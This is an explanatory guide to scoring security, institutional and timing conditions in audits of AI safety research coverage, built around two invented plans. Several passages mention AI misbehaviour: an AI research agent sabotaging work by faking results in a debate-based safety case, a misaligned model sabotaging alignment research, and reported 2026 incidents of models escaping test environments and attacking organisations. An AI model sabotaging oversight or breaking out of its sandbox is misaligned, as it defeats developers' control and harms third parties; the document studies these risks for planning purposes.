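# How to score security, institutions and time in audits of AI safety research coverage

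## What a coverage audit measures, and the needs that research cannot meet

A coverage audit checks which needs of a safety plan some research program is working on and which have no program. A safety plan sets out what people must do and what must be true, from today to a stated safe outcome, for AI development to go safely. The natural users of an audit are funders and research managers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives one practical reason to do one, which is that a funder who ignores what AI companies are already researching may pay to duplicate it. It is harder to notice that nobody is doing a necessary piece of work, because there are no papers on it to find.

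Research cannot meet some of the needs of a safety plan. A laboratory can invent a test that detects a dangerous model, but the company decides whether to keep that model off the market. There appears to be no published standard for scoring such needs in an audit.

### How an audit proceeds

The auditor first chooses a plan, because something can be missing only relative to a plan. The plan must be specific enough to break into parts. *What makes a good ai safety plan*, by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, requires proposed actions to answer "who does what, when, how and why?" An auditor can't check coverage against a plan as vague as "solve alignment somehow" (alignment being the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers intend).

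Next the auditor splits the plan into links. A link is a condition that must hold for the plan to reach its outcome. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, counted eight in Google's plan of April 2025. A research link is one that a research result could satisfy, such as having a test that detects a given failure. A non-research link depends on someone acting, spending, agreeing or waiting, so no research result alone can satisfy it. If either of two conditions would be enough for the plan, the auditor should record them as one link joined by "or", not as two separate requirements.

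The third step is to match each link to the research programs that would make it hold if they succeeded. This takes judgement, because one program can serve several links, one link may need several programs, and the auditor has to decide whether a single paper counts as a program or whether only a team with continuing funds does. Finally, the auditor reports the unmatched links with the date and method of the search, because "unmatched" means only that the search found nobody working on the link.

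The closest current practice to a coverage audit is the agenda that the Alignment Team of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published in May 2025. The team takes a proposal for aligning AI systems, breaks it into the claims it depends on, marks the claims that nobody can yet support, and then looks for specialists, such as complexity theorists and game theorists, whom it can fund to work on them. The team complains that researchers drift towards problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, while other problems stay neglected even when the whole argument depends on them. A coverage audit would address this complaint. From its work on one proposal, the team lists seven empirical and seven theoretical open problems, all of which are research problems.

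### What existing maps of the field count

Several groups have mapped AI safety research. Their maps include much of the matching that a coverage audit requires, but the groups started from the research rather than from a plan.

Delaney and colleagues collected research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, including papers on the companies' websites and papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the 80 papers that bore on building systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They based their categories on existing research agendas and taxonomies and on conversations with experts, and counted each paper once, in the category that fitted it best. Better use of human feedback in training had 31 papers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can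 follow, had 19, robustness had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. Five other categories had between one and three papers each. There were no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems, or on control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to.

A company with a zero in such a count may still have done relevant work. Delaney and colleagues noted that DeepMind had published work on multi-agent problems that the count missed, for reasons such as a first author at another institution or a title without the right search terms. Companies also leave some safety research unpublished for commercial or security reasons. To allow for this, the review also analyses what companies stand to gain from each approach in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. Using both the counts and the incentives, Delaney and colleagues named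 three approaches likely to progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design (new kinds of AI system that are safer by construction), and model organisms of misalignment (small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty to study them).

Control was not among the three, although it had no papers, and later evidence supports leaving it out. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists all three companies among those working on control, so an auditor who used the 2024 counts to call control a gap today would be wrong.

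Arb Research, a consultancy, counts agendas instead of papers in its review of AI safety research. It defines an agenda as a cluster of work with similar methods, aims or people, which may span many papers and organisations. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into about 70 agendas, with some work appearing under more than one. An entry can give the agenda's theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce risk), its funders, its critics, a rough number of full-time staff and the alignment problems it would help with if it succeeded. For unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, Arb estimates 10 to 50 staff and lists 18 outputs.

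This is closer to what an auditor wants, since a staff estimate is better evidence of whether a program is active than a paper count is. It is also thin in places, as "shallow" implies, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. One reader reported that, in the entry on the reader's own group, all three listed outputs had made-up titles but linked to real work, and a listed critique did not seem to exist. Anyone who bases an audit on the review should open the links to check the entries.

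Neither map starts from a complete plan. Delaney and colleagues treat measures that make models harder to steal as a separate topic, and they warn that readers cannot identify good funding opportunities from the counts alone. Arb Research leaves out policy, strategy, standards, legislation and high-security datacentres. These limits are reasonable for a literature review, but a reader who learns which categories have little research still won't know whether a plan needs those categories or something outside them.

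An audit's scope can greatly change which gaps it finds. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a wider definition that included research on AI products already in use. It covered 1,178 safety and reliability papers, out of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, and found gaps in medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes areas like these. Delaney and colleagues could not have found those gaps, because their review covered only research on developing safe systems.

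### Safety cases, and the difficulty they share with audits

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced this engineering method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to fields such as car making and healthcare. It now appears in the safety policies of AI companies and in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* takes its definition of the term from a British Ministry of Defence standard.

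*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows the parts of a safety case. In it, an AI company uses an AI agent to do research inside a datacentre with no outside connection, and the worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Four sub-claims support it: (1) the company trained the agent through debate, and the agent has learned to play well; (2) an agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases; (3) that fraction stays small during use, because training continues; and (4) the setting can tolerate that many errors. Debate is a game in which one AI system challenges another's answers and a judge decides who wins. Each sub-claim has evidence under it, or a space for evidence: signs that further training brings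 little improvement, a proof about the rules of the game, a check that the continued training is set up correctly, and a calculation of how much harm the remaining errors could do. Some of the spaces are blank, including one for evidence that small errors in the judging leave the final answer unchanged, which Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to show. The last part is the assumptions, which are statements that an audit or safety case takes as true without arguing for them. Two of the assumptions here are that the agent is not extremely superhuman and that the datacentre is secure enough.

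The calculation under the fourth sub-claim depends on something that research cannot supply. Suppose the agent takes *n* actions in one run, a fraction *ε* of them are bad, and effective sabotage needs at least *Z* bad actions. The average is then *εn* bad actions per run, and the argument holds if the agent is very unlikely to reach *Z* in a single run. With made-up figures of 1,000 actions, an error rate of 0.001 and a *Z* of 20, the average is one bad action per run, well below 20.

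But the company has to reset the datacentre after every run. If staff skip the reset for thirty runs, the expected number of bad actions that can work together rises to thirty, and the agent has as many as it needs. A better proof about debate would not help. Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the company will follow its own protocol, and they suggest that it commit to regular external verification.

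The reset is a non-research link, and it poses the same problem for an auditor as for the writer of a safety case. The auditor finds no research program that matches it, as might also happen with the blank box about errors in judging, so the two rows look alike in the audit. Research funding might fill the blank box if it went to the right mathematicians, but it will not make a technician carry out a future reset. The writer of the safety case needs evidence about how people will behave, and can offer a written procedure, a promise, a log of past resets or an inspector. These support the claim but do not prove it.

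As UK AISI acknowledges, a safety case for a future system contains many unproven statements, because its writer has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Running the experiments would settle most of these assumptions, but it can't settle assumptions about a company's conduct, because a company that followed its protocol this year can drop it the next.

Safety cases can include evidence about people and institutions, and UK AISI expects them to include evidence about how the AI company is organised. Feakins and colleagues think that writers on AI safety cases neglect this in practice, concentrating on the decision to deploy a model and paying too little attention to the developer's choices before and after. They object in particular to a suggestion, which they find in UK AISI's work, that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems.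 They argue that more capable and more opaque systems probably depend more on the organisation around them. The datacentre example supports their argument, because its whole calculation depends on staff keeping up a routine.

### Four treatments and two invented plans

An auditor can handle a non-research link in one of four ways. They can list the link as an assumption and give the plan a conditional score, which holds only if the listed assumptions do. They can give the link a probability and include it in the plan's overall chance of success. They can record an unowned gap, which is a link that the plan needs but that no named person or body has accepted responsibility for. Or they can declare a scope exclusion, which leaves the link out of the audit and unscored.

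Safety cases already list their assumptions, and field maps list their exclusions. The set of four is a working classification, not an established one.

Two invented plans with made-up numbers make the treatments easier to compare. Only Plan 1 needs a delay in AI development, but both need the developer to keep its model weights secure. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

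| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a delay | Yes | No |
| Research links | 4 | 4 |
| Research links with an active program | 3 | 2 |
| Probability that the weights stay secure | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the developer holds back a model that fails its tests | 0.5 | Not a link |
| Probability that there is enough time | 0.5 | Not a link |
| Probability that the developer runs the agreed tests | Not a link | 0.75 |
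| Probability that the research part succeeds, if all the non-research links hold | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gain in that probability from one available project | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The research part of a plan is its four research links taken together. Its probability is conditional, so the 0.5 for Plan 1 is the chance that the research succeeds if the weights stay secure, the developer holds back a failing model and there is enough time. This probability is separate from the number of active programs, because an active program can fail and a link with no program today may get one later.

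Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects that cost the same. The first would raise the research part of Plan 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, and the second would raise the research part of Plan 2 from 0.3 to 0.35.

Until stated otherwise, the links are independent, so learning whether one holds does not change the probability of any other. In Plan 1, for example, learning that a thief had copied the weights would leave the chance of enough time at 0.5. Real links are rarely independent, and a theft might well speed up a competitor and shorten the time available, but assuming independence keeps the first comparisons simple.

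## Deciding which links lie outside research

Before scoring a plan, an auditor has to separate the links that research could satisfy from those it couldn't. For each link, the auditor asks whether a published result would make it true and, if not, whose action would. If nobody's action would, the link is a fact about the world, and the auditor can only estimate it. This is only a working rule.

To decide whether a link lies outside research, an auditor can imagine that an excellent paper comes out tomorrow and everyone concerned reads it, but nobody changes their behavior. The paper could contain a test for deception, so that test is a research link, but holding back a model that fails it is a non-research link because only managers can do that. If a plan needs capabilities to grow smoothly as developers add computing power, neither the paper nor the managers can make that happen. The auditor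 can score facts of this kind with the non-research links.

Research can show that something is true without making it true, and an auditor could easily confuse the two. Researchers who learn to forecast new capabilities might warn a developer of a sudden jump, but they couldn't prevent it. An auditor who matched this forecasting research to the link "there will be no sudden jumps" would count the link as covered even though nobody is making it true.

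The second question is only about who could act. Google's managers could devote more computing power to alignment research, but they don't own that link unless they have accepted responsibility for it.

### Splitting a mixed link

Many links combine research with other work. For the link "the model weights stay secure", a paper could describe a defence that would stop a given attacker, but the company would still have to buy it, install it and keep it working. If the auditor applies the test to the whole link, the answer to the first question is no, and the auditor will record a need that no research program can fill. This is premature, because the defence may contain an unsolved problem that a funder could pay someone to work on. The opposite mistake is to find a good report on the defence and mark the whole link as covered when no company has installed anything.

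The auditor can avoid both mistakes by splitting the link into two that must both hold. The research part is that a design exists that would stop the stated attacker. The delivery part is that the developer has installed the design and maintains it. The auditor then asks whether the original link would hold if both parts did. If thieves could still get the weights because they were more capable than the design allowed for, the auditor needs another row for the strength of the attackers. The auditor can stop splitting once every row has a single answer to the test.

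Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving divides security work similarly in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a post that gives her own views. First, a policy research organisation defines a problem and proposes solutions. Then a technical organisation develops a usable product. Finally, companies adopt it because someone sells it to them, an industry standard includes it or a regulator requires it. One of her examples is a report by RAND, an American research institute, on securing model weights. Companies adopted it as a voluntary standard, and it now features in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another is location verification for AI chips, which IAPS promoted and Nvidia later developed as a feature.

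An audit that splits a link in two can easily miss Chaver's middle step, development. Outside the AI companies, she finds few organisations that turn proposals into working tools, and for many proposals she finds none. A missing tool wouldn't count as a gap in the literature, and a company can't be blamed for failing to install a tool that doesn't exist. It seems best to count development as part of the research, since an outside team could release a finished design or piece of software for others to use. A funder can pay for that work, so missing development is one of the more useful gaps for an audit to find.

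The two invented plans leave this complication out. They take suitable defences to exist already, so the 0.8 for secure weights concerns delivery alone.

### The eight conditions in Google DeepMind's plan

The eight conditions Dickens lists for Google's 2025 plan in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* are a good trial of the test. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), concerns AI systems at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dickens wrote most of the post soon after the plan came out, finished it a year later and was unsure about companies' current plans, so the trial applies to the plan as it stood in April 2025.

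Four of the conditions concern bootstrapping, in which developers use AI systems that they have already aligned to help align more capable ones.

| Condition | Result of the test | What the paper adds |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities don't make unexpectedly large jumps | Mostly a fact about the world | The assumption covers jumps relative to computing power, data and research effort, not relative to the calendar |
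| There is enough time to work out safeguards | Mixed | Progress may speed up and leave very little calendar time |
| Someone can tell which capability level is dangerous | Research, plus a judgement about tolerable harm | Thresholds can be abstract and need a great deal of analysis |
| Evaluations can bring out dangerous capabilities | Research | How much effort evaluators should make is an open question |
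| Developers can align the AI used for bootstrapping, or easily spot its faults, or do without aligning it | Research | Only an aligned model makes bootstrapping possible |
| Google gives alignment enough computing power | A company's choice | How to apply AI to safety research is left to future work |
| An AI good enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat | Auditors could disagree | Safeguards may contain a misaligned model, but sabotaged research may be hard to spot |
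| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | A fact about the world | Automated researchers should eventually do better at alignment than people |

Dickens's post describes the first condition as a "relatively predictable pace", but Shah and colleagues assume nothing about pace in calendar time. They assume that modest increases in inputs will not bring large jumps in general ability, and they allow for surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Progress could therefore become extremely fast without breaking the assumption, as long as inputs grew just as fast. An auditor who relied on the post alone might greatly overestimate how much the first condition raises the likelihood of the second.

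Two auditors could also classify this condition differently. One might call it a fact about how AI systems improve, while the other could point out that developers decide how much to scale up each training run. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from chance level to over 90% on a task in a single step, and the two they describe both involved roughly ten times more computing power than the previous model. Splitting the link in two would easily settle this. One part would cover whether small increases in inputs bring small gains in capability, which is a fact about the world, and the other would cover whether a developer takes small steps, which is the developer's choice.

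The condition about dangerous capability levels requires a threshold, and research alone can't set one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases the harm an amateur could do by helping them build a bioweapon. Researchers can estimate how much the model helps, but they can't settle how much extra risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to judge which harms count as severe. One auditor might treat this judgement as a detail of the research, while another might give it a separate row that lists a government.

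A condition that says something "can" be done often needs a second row that says someone "does" it. For evaluations, a method that brings out a model's hidden abilities is a research result, and a valuable one, since researchers have raised scores on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques such as letting the model use tools. But the plan also needs someone to apply the method to each new model early enough to matter. Developers can't test constantly, so they leave a safety margin, measured in months or computing power, between the test result that triggers a response and the level they consider dangerous. Keeping to that margin is a delivery link, so it belongs in the second row.

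The four bootstrapping conditions may not all be links in the plan. Dickens treats bootstrapping as a requirement. Shah and colleagues describe automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as their main aim, though they expect to need AI assistance if progress accelerates. They call bootstrapping a key part of safety if anyone ever develops superintelligence, but they leave superintelligence itself to future work. An auditor therefore has to state the plan's safe outcome before deciding whether the four conditions belong in the audit. If that outcome includes safe superintelligence, all four belong.

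The paper also sets a stricter condition than the post for the AI used for bootstrapping. Dickens lists three alternatives, any of which would do, while Shah and colleagues accept only training an aligned model. Their other line of defence limits the damage a misaligned model can cause, but it doesn't make that model try its best to align its successor, and the model could sabotage research that people find hard to verify. An auditor working from the paper would therefore score a harder link than one working from the post.

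The seventh condition depends on how the auditor reads "not an existential threat". It could be a claim about which abilities come together, for instance that a system can be brilliant at alignment research without being able to escape human control, and nobody can make that true by deciding to. Or it could mean that developers can contain such a system, which requires research on control and then staff to carry it out. The eighth condition is less ambiguous. If alignment requires moral progress that an unaligned AI can't contribute to, as Dickens worries it might, no company can change that. A successful solution would show that the condition was already true.

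Dickens says that the plan has many more conditions than these eight. The list omits two that matter here, the security of the weights and the conduct of other developers. Shah and colleagues call governance at least as important as the technical work but leave it outside their paper's scope. They explain that if only one company installs safeguards, a malicious user can switch to a competitor's model. Satisfying the link on other developers' conduct would therefore take action by every other company at the frontier.

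### Security: research, engineering and spending

Shah and colleagues describe several layers of protection for model weights. A company should give staff access only when, and for as long as, they need it, check identities with security keys, and have a dedicated team watch for unusual behaviour. It should make users and internal tools reach the model through a narrow interface, and monitor that interface for data leaving the system. It can also run the model inside hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip that keep data encrypted outside the processor, so that an intruder on the server can't read the weights.

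Much of the work of securing model weights is engineering and spending. Companies in other industries already restrict access and keep logs, which Shah and colleagues call traditional measures. An AI company has to apply them to a large number of people because many teams handle the weights while building a model.

Some problems still need research. Cryptographic methods that could replace the special hardware remain too inefficient for large language models. An attacker with only ordinary access to a model can, over time, recover approximate weights or information about its design, and if this proves to be a practical threat, developers will need ways to detect it. Using enclaves during training is a borderline case. It would require large infrastructure changes and make it harder for engineers to find faults, so an auditor could reasonably enter it as development work.

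The best evidence on how experts see this work comes from *Expert Survey* (IAPS, 2025), by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025, each rating only the areas they knew. Respondents scored their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

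| Area | Importance | Tractability | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 and 6 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |

The gap between the two columns is the survey's main finding on security. But only four people rated weight security, and O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. A tractability score of 3.25 lies between "neutral" and "agree", so the raters were lukewarm about progress but did not think it impossible.

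The wording of the importance statement matters even more for an audit, because it required respondents to suppose that the solutions would be implemented. Their 4.50 therefore supports the claim that research on weight security would be valuable if companies used it, but not the stronger claim that the research will keep weights secure.

The tractability scores are also easy to misread. Weight security could score low because the science is hard or because $10 million buys very little security engineering at a large AI company. O'Brien and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for much of the security work, which they describe as applied engineering that probably needs larger programs lasting several years. They rank areas by multiplying the two scores, which gives weight security about 14.6 out of 25, against 21.25 for the top area, forecasting the capabilities that emerge as models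 grow. That ranking might be a sensible guide for a funder with $10 million, but it isn't a sound basis for an auditor to decide which links a plan needs.

Chaver is more optimistic about making progress. She argues that security problems are well defined and that many techniques already exist, though she acknowledges that cost or human weakness might defeat them. She estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on five neglected problems, including protecting weights and stopping AI systems from running without authorisation, and that this is equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. She compiled the figures by listing organisations and probably missed unpublished work, including work inside AI companies. Her optimism is compatible with the survey if the techniques are known and the main difficulty is turning them into products that companies will pay for. In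 that case, an audit should record research on weight security as active but thinly staffed, and list development and delivery in separate rows.

### Institutions: laws and promises

Some links hold only if a law, a regulator or a public promise changes what a developer does. The auditor should record whether the rule behind each of these links is a law in force, a law not yet in effect or a voluntary promise, since a developer faces different consequences for ignoring each. The auditor should also check whether the rule covers the behaviour the plan needs.

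The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, in the European Union's AI Act existed before August 2026, but providers were still in a grace period. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. An audit from July 2026 would have had to record the rules as not yet enforceable, and would have been out of date within weeks.

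Events in the summer of 2026 showed why coverage matters as much as status. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Both companies were testing the models at the time, and some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. A court may have to rule on this reading. Stan describes a power to evaluate models before release, so it is unclear how early the Commission would step in.

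The Commission's first case is also still at an early stage. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only requested information from the two companies and was assessing their replies, although Punto Informatico described the requests as an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a later Greek report based on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, said that formal investigations might open in December 2026 or January 2027. An auditor could therefore record that a law in force gives developers a reason to manage risks, but that its effect on unreleased models is still untested.

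The main American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators doubt how strict and clear its controls are.

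The accord has since become easier to check. On 3 December the White House announced dates for it, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by that second date. These dates make natural review triggers, the points at which an auditor must recheck an assumption or probability. Failure will be easier to detect than with most voluntary promises, because a company that has no external auditor in January will have broken its promise.

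The accord helps the invented Plan 2 more than the invented Plan 1. Plan 2 needs the developer to run the agreed tests, and outside auditors who check a company's controls could provide evidence about whether it does. Plan 1 needs the developer to hold back a model that fails its tests. The board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems, but none of the four layers includes a promise to withhold a model. An auditor who entered the accord as support for Plan 1's link would credit the companies with a promise they haven't made.

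American law could still change the situation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI. President Trump announced the task force on 4 October 2026 with a 120-day deadline, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

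### Time: a lead, a slowdown or a slow technology

The claim "there is enough time" depends on how long the safety work takes and how much time is left before a dangerous system arrives. Better research methods can shorten the work. Time before the system arrives can come from a developer's lead over its rivals, an agreement to slow down, or slow progress in the technology. If any one of these would give the plan enough time, the auditor should join them with "or". If the plan only says "more time", the auditor can't tell whom to ask for it.

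A lead gives a developer time it can use without anyone else's agreement. For example, a hypothetical company six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend four months on safety work and still be in front. If the two companies were level, the same four months would put it behind. Shah and colleagues note that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead. Keeping a lead also depends on preventing rivals from stealing the model's weights.

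Barnett and Scher (2025) examine this at the level of countries in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one of their four scenarios, the American government races to develop advanced AI and must keep ahead of other countries while avoiding war, theft and loss of control over its own systems. They consider this unacceptably dangerous, partly because racing leaves less opportunity for caution. Their open research questions include how to measure the American lead. An auditor could use that measurement to see how much time there is, but measuring the lead wouldn't provide more time.

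Barnett and Scher prefer an agreed slowdown, which requires several parties to act together. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually to use it for an international halt that might last decades. This link is mixed because researchers can work out how to monitor computing power so that cheating would be detected, but governments have to sign and enforce an agreement. Barnett and Scher also separate the ability to halt from the political will to do so, and an auditor should give each its own row. The White House accord provides neither, because its four layers cover monitoring and audits, and companies still decide how fast to develop AI.

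Their agenda also contains a case where two links, security and time, conflict. Countries might slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. For this to work, security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. Most plans call for the best possible protection for model weights. In this one, better protection could remove the threat that slows development, so the auditor can't score the security link without knowing how the plan is supposed to gain time.

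Without a lead or an agreement, the plan depends on how much calendar time the pace of the technology allows. This is largely a fact about the world, and estimates of it are unstable. Shah and colleagues report three surveys that asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023, so an audit that used the 2022 figure would have relied on a date 13 years later than the next survey's.

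A large part of the uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model to examine this. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, *λ* the extent to which extra research effort produces extra progress, and *β* the extent to which progress gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer hardware, then

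d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

where *k* is a constant. When *λ* equals *β*, the exponent is 1 and efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. When *λ* is larger, every improvement raises the growth rate itself, and progress accelerates sharply. What matters is therefore whether the ratio *λ*/*β* is above or below 1.

The measurements don't settle whether the ratio is above 1. For computer chess, which has the best data, researchers estimated a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. In the other fields they studied, the middle estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which makes growth look too fast, and holds the stock of hardware fixed, which makes growth look too slow. Shah and colleagues conclude that rapid acceleration is plausible,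 and they favour safety measures that a developer could put in place at short notice. More research could narrow these estimates, but if they showed that little time was available, a plan that needed more would have to get it from a lead over competitors or from an agreement.

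## Treating the link as an assumption

The simplest way to handle a non-research link is to assume that it holds and score the rest of the plan. In the invented Plan 1, the auditor assumes that all three non-research links hold, which gives the plan a score of 0.5. Quoting that score without the assumptions overstates what the auditor found.

### How to write an assumption

An assumption is only useful if someone can check later whether it is still true. "The weights stay secure" is poor wording, because a careful thief leaves no trace and the auditor might never learn of the theft. "An outside tester has confirmed within the past year that the agreed defences are working" is better, because the auditor can ask for the tester's report. This statement is also weaker, because a strong attacker can still defeat working defences, and the auditor should note what it leaves out.

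The auditor then names whoever must make the statement true and sets a review trigger. For Plan 1, the entries might look like this:

| Link | Checkable statement | Who must make it true | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay secure | An outside tester has confirmed within the past year that the agreed defences are working | The developer's head of security | The tester's next report, or news of a theft |
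| The developer holds back a model that fails its tests | The developer has not released or used any model that failed the agreed tests | The chief executive and the board | Each new model, or a change in the company's safety policy |
| There is enough time | No developer has a system above a stated capability level before 1 January 2032 | Every leading developer, and the governments that could restrain them | A jump in test results, or a major new forecast |

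A name in the third column only identifies the person for the auditor to ask. That person may not have agreed to anything. The head of security, for example, may never have heard of the plan.

The last row is the hardest to check because no single person can make it true, and until 2032 the auditor can only confirm that it hasn't failed yet. It helps to have both kinds of trigger for a statement like this. A fixed date lets the auditor notice slow changes that no single event would reveal, and an event trigger prompts a check after a sudden change that a yearly review could miss for months.

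Finally, the auditor attaches the assumptions to every score that depends on them, including scores in summaries and charts. "Plan 1: 0.5" becomes "Plan 1: 0.5 if the weights stay secure, the developer holds back failing models and no dangerous system arrives before 2032". The longer label is clumsy, but it lets readers dispute assumptions they wouldn't see if the auditor had left the link out.

### The case for assuming

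Conditional scores let researchers judge what they know about. A specialist in detecting deception can estimate whether a new test will work, but probably knows no more than anyone else about whether a company's board would delay a profitable product. If the auditor asks the specialist for the plan's overall chance of success, the answer combines an informed estimate with a guess, and nobody can separate them afterwards. The IAPS survey of technical research areas avoided this problem by asking respondents to assume that someone would implement the solutions.

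A reader who is unsure about the assumptions can also check whether the conclusions follow from them. Andy Masley did this as an early reviewer of *AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Masley as having no idea whether the scenario is right about the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment or the economics. Masley took those views as given and was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions.

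Assumptions also let people divide the work. The safety case based on debate, in which an AI agent does research inside a closed datacentre, assumes that the datacentre is secure enough. Mathematicians can therefore study the rules of debate while security engineers work on the datacentre. This works only if both groups mean the same thing by "secure enough". If the mathematicians assume protection against a hostile government and the engineers are building protection against ordinary criminals, both could succeed and the safety case would still fail. A checkable statement that both groups have read makes such a mismatch much easier to notice.

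Assumptions can also help people prepare. Favourable conditions may arrive suddenly and not last, and research that starts only then could finish too late. In AI 2040, each country has to check what the other is doing in its datacentres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. If the two governments reached an agreement before it was ready, they would have to wait or rely on trust. A funder who assumes an agreement will come has a reason to pay for the technology now.

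### What happens to research priorities

If all the projects belong to one plan, conditional scores usually rank them correctly. In Plan 1, the probability that all three non-research links hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose we compare the project that adds 0.10 to the chance of research success with another that adds 0.04. Multiplying both by 0.2 gives 0.020 and 0.008, so the first project is still two and a half times as valuable as the second. A research manager who has already committed to Plan 1 can therefore choose between them without estimating the non-research links.

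A funder choosing between plans can't do this, because the multipliers differ.

| | Plan 1 project | Plan 2 project |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if all the non-research links hold | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Probability that they all hold | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 |
| Gain in the plan's overall chance of success | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The Plan 1 project looks twice as good as the Plan 2 project on conditional scores, but after multiplication the Plan 2 project is one and a half times as good. A funder who relied on the conditional scores would have picked the wrong project. This would happen even with perfect research estimates, because Plan 1 requires much more of people outside research.

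The funder doesn't need precise figures for every link to notice the problem. Both plans need secure weights, so that 0.8 cancels out of the comparison. The remaining links hold with a probability of 0.25 in Plan 1 and 0.75 in Plan 2, so a Plan 1 project has to add more than three times as much as a Plan 2 project to be the better choice. The Plan 1 project under consideration adds only twice as much. For it to be the better choice with the other figures unchanged, the probability of enough time would have to be above 0.75, instead of 0.5. Two people who disagree about the exact probability might easily agree on whether it is above 0.75.

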